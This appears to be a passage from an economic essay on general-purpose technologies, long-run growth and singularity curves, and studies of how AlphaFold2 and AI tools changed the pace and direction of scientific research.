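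The vocabulary measure sets a low bar, because a class counts as soon as electrical terms turn up in it. It shows how far electricity had spread, but not how much each field depended on it. Even so, it captures something that the other measures miss. Suppose that in 1935 somebody patented a washing machine with an ordinary electric motor and a new kind of drum:

| Measure | Does the washing machine count as evidence of electricity's influence? |
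|---|---|
| Citations | Only if the patent cites an electrical one, which it has little reason to do |
| Electrical vocabulary | Yes, because the description mentions the motor |
| Claims in several fields | No, because only the drum is new |
| Industrial productivity | Only if laundries buy the machine and become more productive |

Patent citations and claims mostly track advances in electrical engineering, while the vocabulary of patents also picks up inventions that assume electricity is available, such as a washing machine with an electric motor. A measure of whether electricity redirected invention should include these, because nobody would have designed them for a world without electricity.

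### Technologies that help people invent

Some technologies matter mainly because inventors in other fields use them. In *Invention Machines*, Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas (2017) searched for these technologies in a database of 90 million patents from about 160 patent offices. Their "invention machines" resemble the microscope and other inventions that provide a method of inventing. They compared how many citations each field's patents received in each year from 1920 on, allowing for differences among patent offices and in each field's size and citation habits. The main results cover about 54 million patents because they exclude those from after 2000, which had not had time to collect many citations.

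The influence of mechanical engineering and chemistry stayed close to the average until about 1970, then declined, while that of electrical engineering rose. Instruments were above average throughout the period, almost entirely because of control technology, the devices that regulate machines and industrial processes. Over the century, these devices changed from mechanical to electrical. Computers rose above the average after 1970, and digital communications climbed even faster. Koutroumpis and colleagues were surprised that the influence of computing was less persistent than that of control instruments.

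Computing also changed other fields by becoming part of their inventions. Citations to patents on methods of analysing biological materials began to rise in the 1980s, and the highly cited ones tended to belong to digital communications or data processing as well. Biology may therefore not have produced a new tool for invention on its own.

This is the broadest long-run evidence on the direction of invention, but it relies on citations, so it will understate the influence of technologies so familiar that inventors no longer cite them. The basic measure also counts citations from a patent's own field, which can make a field seem influential just because it produces many patents. The data also don't show how much the order in which technologies developed could have differed, given that some depended on others, as computers did on electricity.

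### What the label leaves open

Bekar and colleagues want to keep the concept of a general-purpose technology but stop using it to predict growth. Their definition keeps the familiar criteria of wide use, continual improvement and prompting further inventions. They also require the technology to develop together with a cluster of supporting technologies, help make possible others that transform society, and have no close substitute. The last condition addresses an earlier objection by the economic historian Alexander Field that even the felt-tip pen might qualify.

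The definition of a general-purpose technology deliberately does not require faster growth. Lasers qualify, with uses from astronomy to shop checkouts, but they caused little economic upheaval because they fitted into existing workplaces. In a computer model that Carlaw and Lipsey built in 2011, several general-purpose technologies are usually in use at once, at different stages of development, and their effects on growth tend to cancel out. Growth surges only occasionally, for instance when two technologies arrive together or one is unusually powerful.

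Bekar and colleagues also argue that missing evidence cannot prove that a technology is not general-purpose, since researchers may have looked in the wrong place. That is a fair reply to a study of patents, but it makes the concept hard to test. They do accept that a technology becomes a doubtful candidate if nobody can find the defining characteristics in its history. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology would therefore not settle whether it will raise the growth rate.

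### Productivity in two eras and five countries

In the handbook chapter *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared the electrical and information technology eras in the United States. They dated the start of each era to the year the technology reached a 1 per cent share in the median industry. This was 1894 for electricity, measured by its share of horsepower, and 1971 for information technology, measured by its share of equipment and other capital. They dated the end of the electrical era to 1929, when adoption levelled off.

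In both the electricity and information technology eras, productivity at first grew more slowly than in the decades just before, even as patents and trademarks increased and more companies joined and left the stock market. The price of information technology fell at least 100 times as fast as that of electricity, and patenting rose more steeply in the information technology era, but the productivity slowdown was also worse. Electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries, which may partly explain why its slowdown was milder.

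From this comparison, Jovanovic and Rousseau expected American growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. So far they have been wrong, since productivity grew only about half as fast between 2005 and 2019 as it had in those decades. Faster growth later in the period could still make the forecast correct, but if AI caused it, that would be weak support for a theory about computers. The comparison also rests on only two eras, and their dates are debatable because inventors were still finding new uses for electricity long after 1929.

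If electricity raised productivity in general, it should have done so outside America too. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared electricity use per factory worker with manufacturing output per worker in five countries.

| Country | Growth of manufacturing productivity between the world wars |
|---|---|
| United States | About 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, up from 1.9 per cent in 1900–1913 |
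| Britain | About twice the pre-1913 rate, spread over the 1920s and 1930s |
| Japan | Some acceleration, though its timing depends on the statistical method |
| France | About twice the earlier rate in the 1920s, then stagnation |
| Germany | 2.8 per cent a year in 1925–1938, against 2.1 per cent before 1913, too small a difference to be statistically significant |

Britain, France, Germany and Japan followed similar paths in adopting electricity, but not in productivity. Even in America, the long-run productivity trend rose much less than the growth of the 1920s suggests, because part of that growth was a temporary upswing. Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that electric power brought no general boost to productivity.

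They also dispute David and Wright's account that British factories had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. Electricity was in use across British manufacturing by then, but for much of the period an American worker used about three times as much as a European one. In 1935, British manufacturers paid roughly 50 per cent more for electricity than American manufacturers did. A country can therefore adopt a technology widely without using it intensively.

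Ristuccia and Solomou then looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use grew faster than employment in 97 of them, but the correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in productivity was only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. However, five years is very short for a technology whose effects are so delayed, and these five included a severe slump and a recovery. In Sweden, Kander and colleagues found that the effects typically took two to seven years to appear. By contrast with the British result, Petralia found in a 2017 draft on American counties from 1860 to 1930 that incomes and wages rose as electrical invention spread. The five-country study is good evidence against an automatic boost from electricity, but it does not show that electricity had no effect.

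### Two per cent a year

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since around 1870. At that rate it doubles every 35 years and grows nearly twentyfold over 150 years. At 20 per cent a year, it would double in less than four years. The 2 per cent trend has outlasted the Great Depression and two world wars, and it shows no lasting change from electricity, cars, antibiotics or computers.

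Economists focus on the leading economy because it cannot grow by copying. Japan after the Second World War and China after 1980 grew several times as fast as the leader for decades, largely by adopting existing foreign technologies. Their experience suggests that a society can absorb new technology much faster than 2 per cent growth requires, at least when someone else has already worked out how to use it.

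On one reading of the record, new technologies, however impressive, do not raise the growth rate, because something slower limits it, such as the time people take to learn and reorganise. AI would not raise it either. On another reading, growth would have slowed without each new technology, because the possibilities of the old ones were running out. This happens in Carlaw and Lipsey's model, where, if no further general-purpose technologies arrive, improvements to the existing ones bring diminishing returns and growth eventually stops.

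Research effort has risen twentyfold since 1930 with no lasting acceleration in growth, which favours the second reading. One reason more effort might be necessary, according to *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), is that inventors have to search through ever more possible combinations of existing technologies. On this view, even a very important technology might only keep growth at its old rate, as Baily and colleagues noted of generative AI.

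Neither reading explains why growth has been so steady. If each technology had arrived just in time by luck, growth should have been more erratic. Overlapping technologies whose effects cancel out would help to explain the steadiness, as would a research workforce that grew fairly smoothly for a century. The second explanation matters more for AI, because artificial researchers could multiply far faster than human ones have. A long run of steady growth is strong evidence about what happens when research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if effort doubled every year.

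### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

Growth of 2 per cent a year is very fast by the standards of earlier centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by about 0.05 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.5 per cent between 1820 and 1870, and 1.3 per cent between 1870 and 1913. Output per person doubles in about 1,400 years at the first rate and in about 54 years at the last. The Industrial Revolution is the best historical candidate for a discontinuity because it raised the growth rate itself, and the increase lasted.

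A rise in growth counts as a break from the past only if the earlier trend would not have predicted it. The economist Michael Kremer argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that growth had been accelerating all along. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have still more ideas. By Kremer's figures, the growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size for most of history.

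Suppose such a population takes 1,000 years to double. Its size and growth rate have then both doubled, so the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on. All the doublings fit within 2,000 years, at the end of which the population would be infinite. This is called a growth singularity. Such a curve looks almost flat for thousands of years and then shoots upwards, with no break.

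Kremer also used a test that did not depend on the shape of the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off Australia, Tasmania and the Americas from the largest landmass, Eurasia and Africa. If larger populations produce more technology, the biggest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500. The regions did rank in that order, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. But four regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

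Robin Hanson, another economist, described much the same history as a series of eras, each with a steady growth rate, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his later, rounded figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. A third speed-up of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, although two past transitions are very little evidence for predicting another.

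David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), added random shocks to the accelerating curve and fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the central projection, output became infinite in about 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limited natural resources. Recent growth has also been slower than the model would have predicted.

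An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated, with some humour, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in the 1960s, at just over 2 per cent a year, and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Richer families chose to have fewer children, so better technology stopped producing more people. In the models of AI research described earlier, machines take the place of those extra people, because a richer society can build more machines even if it has fewer children.

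Garfinkel, who later compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, doubts that the ancient evidence can support any of these curves. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel argued that estimates for the distant past are largely guesswork, and that the accelerating pattern is hard to find between the spread of farming and the modern era. Estimates of the world's population in the year 1, for example, range from about 170 million to about 400 million. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 500 million in AD 1500:

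| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037 per cent | 0.072 per cent |
| 400 million | 0.046 per cent | 0.015 per cent |

Growth roughly doubled after the year 1 if we use the low estimate, as Kremer did, but fell by two-thirds if we use the high one. Both estimates are published, so whether growth in the ancient world appears to have accelerated can depend on which figure we choose for one date. Estimates of output are even less reliable because they also require a guess at how much each person produced.

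The criticism is convincing, but it undermines confident claims on both sides, because the data cannot show whether growth before 1500 was accelerating or steady. The data leave little doubt that the growth rate rose many times over after about 1800, so a large and lasting rise is possible. The likelihood of another depends on what caused the first, which the growth curves alone cannot show.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

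World output is a slow-moving average, so it could hide sharp breaks in particular technologies. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports a search for such breaks by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. For each measure, such as the longest bridge or the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new record represented. They found ten events that clearly represented more than 100 years of progress at once, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

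The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern* (launched in 1858), and the George Washington Bridge of 1931, which nearly doubled the record span. These cases show that large jumps happen, but the count doesn't show how often, because the researchers began with events that they or other people had suggested as likely examples. The cases are also not all independent, since the *Great Eastern* laid the 1866 cable.

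Measuring a jump in years can also exaggerate it. If a record has been improving by 0.1 per cent a year, a product that is only 12 per cent better is more than a century ahead of the trend. The choice of measure matters as much. The first nuclear weapons were several thousand years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were an improvement per dollar.

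Six of the ten jumps came after 1870, and none of them obviously changed the 2 per cent trend. In 1987, for example, physicists announced a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at 93 degrees above absolute zero, up from a record of about 35 a year earlier. The ceramic was brittle and hard to make into wire, and nearly forty years later most hospital scanners still use the older superconductors, which have to be kept much colder, at greater expense.

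## AlphaFold2 as a natural experiment

Protein science advanced suddenly in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted protein shapes almost as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. In July 2021, DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions online for free. Protein scientists keep unusually complete public records of what they work on, so economists can check whether research then sped up, changed direction or both. The main studies agree on part of the answer but seem to contradict one another on the rest.

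### What the predictions replaced

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape, called the protein's structure, largely determines what the protein can do. HIV, for example, needs a protein called protease to multiply. Biologists first reported the structure of HIV protease in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit into the protein and block it, and the first of the resulting drugs, saquinavir, won approval in 1995.

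Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from an organism's DNA, but the protein's shape is hard to find. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they purify the protein, grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at the crystals and work out the shape from how the rays scatter. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that one structure costs about $100,000 or more and takes months to years. In half a century of experiments, biologists had found the structures of about 130,000 proteins, fewer than one in a thousand of those known. At $100,000 each, finding the structures of 200 million proteins would cost $20 trillion.

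Computer scientists had long tried to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. Every two years since 1994, they have competed to predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Until 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges treated as equal to an experiment. Nobody extending the earlier trend would have predicted these scores, so AI produced a clear discontinuity in this one task. By July 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

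### Separating pace from direction

Economists can measure the pace of research by counting the structures that biologists deposit in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive. To measure its direction, they need to compare research on proteins whose structures had already been solved before AlphaFold2's release with research on proteins whose structures had not. Biologists learned little from the release about the solved proteins and a great deal about the unsolved ones. If the predictions changed what people studied, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown relative to research on the solved ones.

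This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after the release, papers on solved proteins fell from 1,000 a year to 900, while papers on unsolved proteins rose from 500 to 540. Without AlphaFold2, papers on unsolved proteins would presumably also have fallen by 10 per cent, to 450. The actual figure was 540, so the estimated effect of AlphaFold2 is an increase of 20 per cent. A funding cut that reduced all protein research by the same proportion would not change this estimate.

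The method assumes that, without AlphaFold2, research on the two groups would have changed at the same rate. Nobody can prove that, but researchers can check whether the rates were similar before AlphaFold2.

The 20 per cent estimate is also relative. It would be the same if work on unsolved proteins stayed level and work on solved ones fell by a sixth. Difference-in-differences can therefore show that research changed direction, but not whether it sped up overall.

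### Biologists kept doing experiments

Hill and Stein first measured pace by counting the structures that biologists deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The rate barely changed after AlphaFold2's release. Papers reporting new structures also appeared in leading journals about as often as before. More than 60 per cent of the structures deposited near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects.

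One reason to keep experimenting is that the predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, who compared about 100 structures and estimated that AlphaFold2 had seriously misplaced about 10 per cent of the amino acids it predicted with the most confidence. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, although many proteins change shape when they bind to something. Paul Adams of Berkeley Lab considers the predictions very useful for broad comparisons among proteins, but not a substitute for experimental data when designing a drug to fit a particular protein. Structural biologists, many of whom have tenure, may also keep experimenting because they prefer the work they trained for.

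AlphaFold2 did change how crystallographers solved structures. In a shortcut called molecular replacement, they start from the known structure of a similar protein instead of building a model from scratch. This generally works only if the two proteins share at least 30 per cent of their sequence, but a predicted structure can be used in place of the known one. Among proteins with no similar solved structure, use of the shortcut rose from just under 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

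If one step became easier but total output stayed the same, the slow steps were probably elsewhere, such as purifying proteins and growing crystals. AlphaFold2 may also have led biologists to attempt harder proteins, which would not show up in a simple count.

### A shift towards unsolved proteins

To measure the direction of research, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database whose curators link important proteins to the research papers about them. Of the 546,646 proteins in the sample, 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2's release. After the release, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. These figures exclude papers that reported structures. By 2024, the relative increase had grown to between 35 and 40 per cent.

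One such paper concerned fertilisation in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, which led the team to propose that it and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea.

The relative figures make the shift sound larger than it was. Between 2017 and 2020, about 44 per cent of the papers were on the unsolved proteins. A rise of 22 per cent relative to papers on the solved proteins, the middle estimate, would take that share to about 49 per cent.

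The figures also don't show that protein research sped up. The number of papers a year in the database was lower after 2021, by about 39 per cent for solved proteins and 29 per cent for unsolved ones, probably because curators take years to catch up with new papers. This delay should affect the comparison between the two groups much less than the totals, provided it is about the same for both.

Hill and Stein made another comparison, which was possible because DeepMind published no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids. Among very short unsolved proteins, those with predictions gained far more research than those without. The increase in 2024 could be anywhere from twofold to 200-fold, so the comparison is evidence for the direction of the effect but not much help in estimating its size.

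### No visible shift in drug research

Before developing a drug, chemists test which molecules bind to the protein they want to affect. Hill and Stein found no sign that chemists had shifted these tests towards the unsolved proteins. Their central estimate is a relative rise of 2 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 34 per cent. Drug research could therefore have shifted as much as basic research did without the study detecting it. Companies also keep many tests secret.

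If the result is right, a lack of biological knowledge could plausibly explain it. Companies have little reason to test drugs against a protein until somebody knows what it does and how it contributes to a disease. Finding that out takes experiments on cells and animals, and knowing the protein's structure replaces few of them. By one estimate, as many as 4,500 human proteins could respond to drugs, and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them, so suitable targets are not scarce. Hill told Kellogg Insight, for *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up.

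The comparison could also miss faster drug research on familiar proteins, because it measures only whether unsolved ones gained ground.

### More structures of familiar proteins

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) studied which protein structures biologists chose to solve. Gans's general theory had allowed that AI could lead researchers to stay closer to what is known, and the protein data seemed to confirm that this happened.

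Their comparison relies on AlphaFold2 being surer of some proteins than of others. It rates its confidence in the position of each amino acid from 0 to 100. Mohnen and Gans call the share of a protein that scores at least 70 its coverage, and they followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 to see whether those with higher coverage attracted more experiments after the release. These are their estimates for a fully covered protein, relative to one with no coverage:

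| Type of structure deposited | Change after the release |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Follow-up structures of proteins already solved | +64% |
| New shapes of the same protein | +41% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| Folds unlike any in the archive | −62% |

First structures of unsolved proteins also fell, by 31 per cent, from a base of about two per thousand proteins a year. But when Mohnen and Gans repeated the test with a pretend release date of 2016, they found a fall then too, so part of the decline predates AlphaFold2. The safer conclusion is that first structures did not rise. The proteins that biologists did solve for the first time tended to be closer to ones they already knew.

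Many of the follow-up structures showed something new, such as a protein's shape when bound to another molecule. But the fastest-growing type of follow-up, up 176 per cent, only measured a known structure again. Some of these repeat measurements may be useful checks on a prediction, but others may add little.

The headline figures extrapolate beyond most of the data, because hardly any proteins have zero coverage and the average is 87 per cent. Comparing the top quarter of proteins by coverage with the bottom quarter gives a more realistic difference of 14 per cent for all structures and 21 per cent for follow-ups.

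The raw trend also runs the other way, as total deposits rose most among proteins with low coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this largely to better cryo-electron microscopes, which image frozen proteins and are especially good for the large and membrane-bound ones that AlphaFold2 predicts less well. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the 41 per cent figure depends on how well they adjusted for the new microscopes and other differences among proteins.

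Their result is consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that total output was flat. Suppose well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins each accounted for 100 structures a year, and those numbers then changed to 117 and 83. The total would still be 200, but the well-predicted proteins would have gained 41 per cent relative to the others. Mohnen and Gans's estimates also grow from year to year, so data that end in early 2024 would miss much of the effect.

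### A decline in novelty that stopped

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same archive. They grouped proteins that share at least 70 per cent of their sequence, and called a structure novel if biologists had not solved any protein in its group before the previous year. The share of novel structures in the average project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above its earlier trend.

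The decline stopped among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently but not among the rest, which is some evidence that AlphaFold2 was the cause. It also stopped only among papers citing AlphaFold, but this is weaker evidence because biologists who would have studied unusual proteins anyway have the most use for predictions. If they now cite AlphaFold, the citing papers will tend to be about unusual proteins even if AlphaFold2 hasn't changed which proteins anyone studies. The same problem affects the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) finding that AlphaFold2 use is strongly associated with novel structures.

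Other things changed at about the same time, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Laboratories reopened after the pandemic, and other AI tools for studying proteins appeared.

They also examined 248,191 papers by researchers who use protein structures rather than produce them. By 2025, the share of these papers on genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above the old trend. The gain was 5.2 points when compared with gene papers that did not use structures. The share on neglected human genes was 3.2 points above trend, a relative increase of about 29 per cent.

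### Why the studies disagree

The studies mostly agree about researchers who use protein structures. Hill and Stein relied on curators' lists, and Sun and colleagues on software that picks out gene names in abstracts, yet both found a move towards less-studied proteins. The studies disagree about researchers who produce structures. A prediction can encourage a geneticist to study an unsolved protein by supplying the missing structure, but it can also discourage a crystallographer from solving that protein, because a rough version of the result is already available.

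Even among producers, the meaning of "novel" varies. Hill and Stein's definition applies to users' research, but it is included here to show how far the three differ:

| Sequence shared with the closest solved protein | Unsolved, for Hill and Stein | Novel, for Sun and colleagues | First in its family, for Mohnen and Gans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

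AlphaFold2 may have drawn biologists away from both very familiar and very remote proteins (the top and bottom rows) towards those in between (the middle row), though neither study tests this directly. With such a shift, Sun and colleagues would record more novelty while Mohnen and Gans would record fewer new families, and both findings would be correct.

The estimated effect also depends on the baseline. Suppose novelty was 66 per cent in 2017, fell by 1.2 points a year to 61.2 per cent in 2021, and then stayed there. Average novelty would be 2.4 points lower after the release than before it, but novelty in 2024 would be 3.6 points higher than if the decline had continued. Mohnen and Gans compare the periods before and after without extending the old trend, so they may attribute part of an older decline to AlphaFold2, as their 2016 test suggests. Sun and colleagues extend the trend, so they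 may overestimate AlphaFold2's positive effect if the decline was already levelling off.

The samples also differ. Mohnen and Gans followed only proteins that were in SwissProt before 2017, and curators choose SwissProt proteins for their importance. Sun and colleagues used the whole archive. If biologists used predictions to explore more obscure proteins, much of that work would be missing from Mohnen and Gans's data.

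According to Hill and Stein, Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts very well, especially where few other researchers needed the structure. Hill and Stein found hardly any such move in the field as a whole. Both findings can be true if biologists choose proteins that are harder to predict within each class while the field shifts towards classes that are easier to predict.

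Qian's result looks like the opposite of Mohnen and Gans's finding that well-predicted proteins gain. Mohnen and Gans point out that Qian's result is about X-ray work on proteins with very high confidence scores, where a prediction comes closest to replacing the experiment. The clearest gain they found, 68 per cent, was in cryo-electron microscopy, where a predicted structure helps researchers interpret a blurry image.

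The evidence that AlphaFold2 changed the direction of research is therefore good for researchers who use protein structures and mixed for those who produce them. Applying Sun and colleagues' trend test to new families and new folds across the whole archive would resolve much of the dispute.

### Where a tool adds the most information

AI learns from past research, so one might expect it to help most with well-studied subjects and draw scientists towards them. Sun and colleagues argue that this depends on where a tool adds the most information. Their measure is a ratio:

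r(z) = chance of success with the tool ÷ chance of success without it

Here z is a project's distance from existing knowledge. If r falls as z rises, the tool helps most where data are plentiful and reinforces established research. If r rises with z, it helps most where data are thin, and research should shift towards projects further from existing knowledge.

Suppose a biologist can study how a familiar protein binds to a drug, which is worth 10 points if it works, or solve a remote protein for the first time, which is worth 40. The costs are equal, so the biologist picks the project with the higher expected value:

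| | Familiar protein | Remote protein | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% × 10 = 6 | 10% × 40 = 4 | Familiar |
| Tool that helps most where data are plentiful | 90% × 10 = 9 | 11% × 40 = 4.4 | Familiar |
| Tool that helps most where data are thin | 66% × 10 = 6.6 | 30% × 40 = 12 | Remote |
| The same tool, if its prediction halves the value of the remote structure | 66% × 10 = 6.6 | 30% × 20 = 6 | Familiar |

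Only the tool in the third row changes the biologist's choice, even though it raises the average chance of success slightly less than the tool in the second row. A tool's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it affects the direction of research.

The last row adds Mohnen and Gans's main objection. A prediction makes a remote protein easier to solve, but it also reveals part of the answer, which reduces the reward for solving it. The experiment on the familiar protein keeps its value because AlphaFold2 does not predict how the drug binds. In their model, what biologists do depends on which effect is stronger.

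Sun and colleagues use molecular replacement before AlphaFold2 as an example of a tool that reinforced established research, because it needed a similar protein whose structure was already solved. AlphaFold2 seems different. Its average confidence is almost the same for unsolved proteins as for solved ones (87.5 against 87.8), although biologists knew much less about the shapes of the unsolved ones. There is also evidence that AlphaFold2 made molecular replacement more common for proteins without solved relatives.

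AlphaFold2 works by comparing a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. It can do well without a similar solved structure, but it becomes less reliable when few related sequences exist. It may therefore expand research into protein families whose sequences are known but whose structures are not, while offering little help with proteins that have no known relatives.

### Today's experiments as tomorrow's training data

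AlphaFold2 learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, and later systems will learn from whatever biologists add to it. If AI influences which experiments biologists do, it also influences what future AI can learn. Mohnen and Gans warn that the archive could grow quickly while covering new kinds of protein more slowly.

They attribute this to a gap between private and public benefit. Suppose a follow-up structure is worth $30,000 more to a laboratory than a remote one, leaving aside any use as training data. As training data, the remote structure would be worth $100,000 to the developers and users of later AI, but the laboratory would receive only $10,000 of that. The laboratory therefore chooses the follow-up, although society would gain more from the remote structure.

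*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) cites evidence that the archive was already skewed towards proteins that are easy to purify and study. The paper also reports that AlphaFold does not reliably predict the structures of proteins that switch between folds, and that it can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Biologists who trust such a prediction have less reason to run the experiment that would correct it, so the error could carry over into later systems. AlphaFold2's developers also trained it partly on its own high-confidence predictions.

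The warning is plausible, but Mohnen and Gans did not test whether later systems perform worse. Some of their data are even encouraging, because AlphaFold2's successors need new shapes and structures with other molecules attached as training data. The falls of 49 and 62 per cent are also measured relative to poorly predicted proteins. The estimates would show the same falls if biologists had moved their most exploratory work to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, which would give the archive more data where AI is weakest.

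Governments have paid for broader coverage before. Between 2000 and 2017, the American Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins from large families with no known structure. Fewer than 3 per cent of its targets led to a deposited structure, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Mohnen and Gans suggest that similar programmes, grants or prizes could reward experiments that are mainly useful for later AI.

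### What one narrow tool can show about transformative AI

AlphaFold2 increased the number of available protein structures about 1,500-fold, yet it shifted the balance of basic research by tens of per cent at most and had no detectable effect on early drug research. This is some of the best direct evidence that bottlenecks can block most of the effect of a huge advance in one task. This evidence applies to a tool that does a single job while people do nearly everything else.

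Transformative AI would do many of the other jobs too. It could search all 200 million structures for promising patterns, suggest what each protein does and plan experiments to find out. People or machines would still have to grow the cells, run the animal tests and conduct the clinical trials. The AlphaFold2 studies are therefore more informative about AI that predicts than about AI that also controls laboratories.

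The number of biologists also limits what the studies can show. A scientist who takes up a neglected protein usually has to put another aside, so new opportunities tend to redirect research more than they expand it. If AI could do the work of millions of additional researchers, research on neglected and familiar proteins could grow at the same time. The share of research devoted to neglected proteins might then change little, even if the pace of research increased enormously.

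Protein structure was unusually well suited to AI. Developers had fifty years of public data in a standard format, a precise goal and a regular competition to measure progress. Fields without these advantages may not see such a sudden jump.

DeepMind's decision to give the predictions away probably mattered as well. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish a larger share of the papers in top journals. If a company kept a similar tool for its own drug programmes, the choice of proteins to study would depend much more on its commercial interests.

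Some early effects also fade. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examined whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work with computer scientists more often, and found that the estimated effect shrank between 2022 and 2024. It attributes this to easier versions of the software, which made expert help less necessary. Effects on medicine will take longer to measure. Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, so one that began with a 2021 prediction would normally reach patients between 2031 and 2036.

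## What AI use does to the spread of research topics and ideas

AlphaFold2, a single tool in one field, seems to have drawn many users of protein structures towards neglected proteins. But in the best-known study of AI across the natural sciences, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers do.

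### Forty-one million papers

Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of applying it. To find the papers that used AI, they trained a language model on titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as positive examples. The model classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total, as using AI.

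Twelve experts checked the model by labelling 220 papers from each discipline, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really used AI, with recall, the share of AI papers that the model managed to flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90, for example, scores about 0.87. High precision is harder to achieve when AI papers are rare. If the model wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the other papers, it would make about 41,000 mistakes, or 13 per cent of all the papers it flagged. Such mistakes should mostly make the two groups look more alike, so they probably did not create the differences between them.

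Hao and colleagues measured breadth by using another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers, found the centre of each set, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They did this 1,000 times per discipline.

| | AI users or papers, compared with others |
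|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Expected time for a junior scientist to become a project leader | 7.33 years, against 8.70 |
| Team size | 19 per cent smaller |
| Distance from the centre to the farthest paper | 4.63 per cent shorter |
| Citations among papers that cite the same earlier work | 22 per cent fewer |

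AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of some two hundred subfields. A single unusual paper can determine the distance used to measure this range, but a second measure, which covers the whole set of papers, also showed AI papers clustering around fewer problems.

### What shrank by 4.63 per cent

The 4.63 per cent figure is a difference in distance, not the share of topics that have disappeared. On a flat map, a circle with a radius 4.63 per cent shorter would cover about 9 per cent less area.

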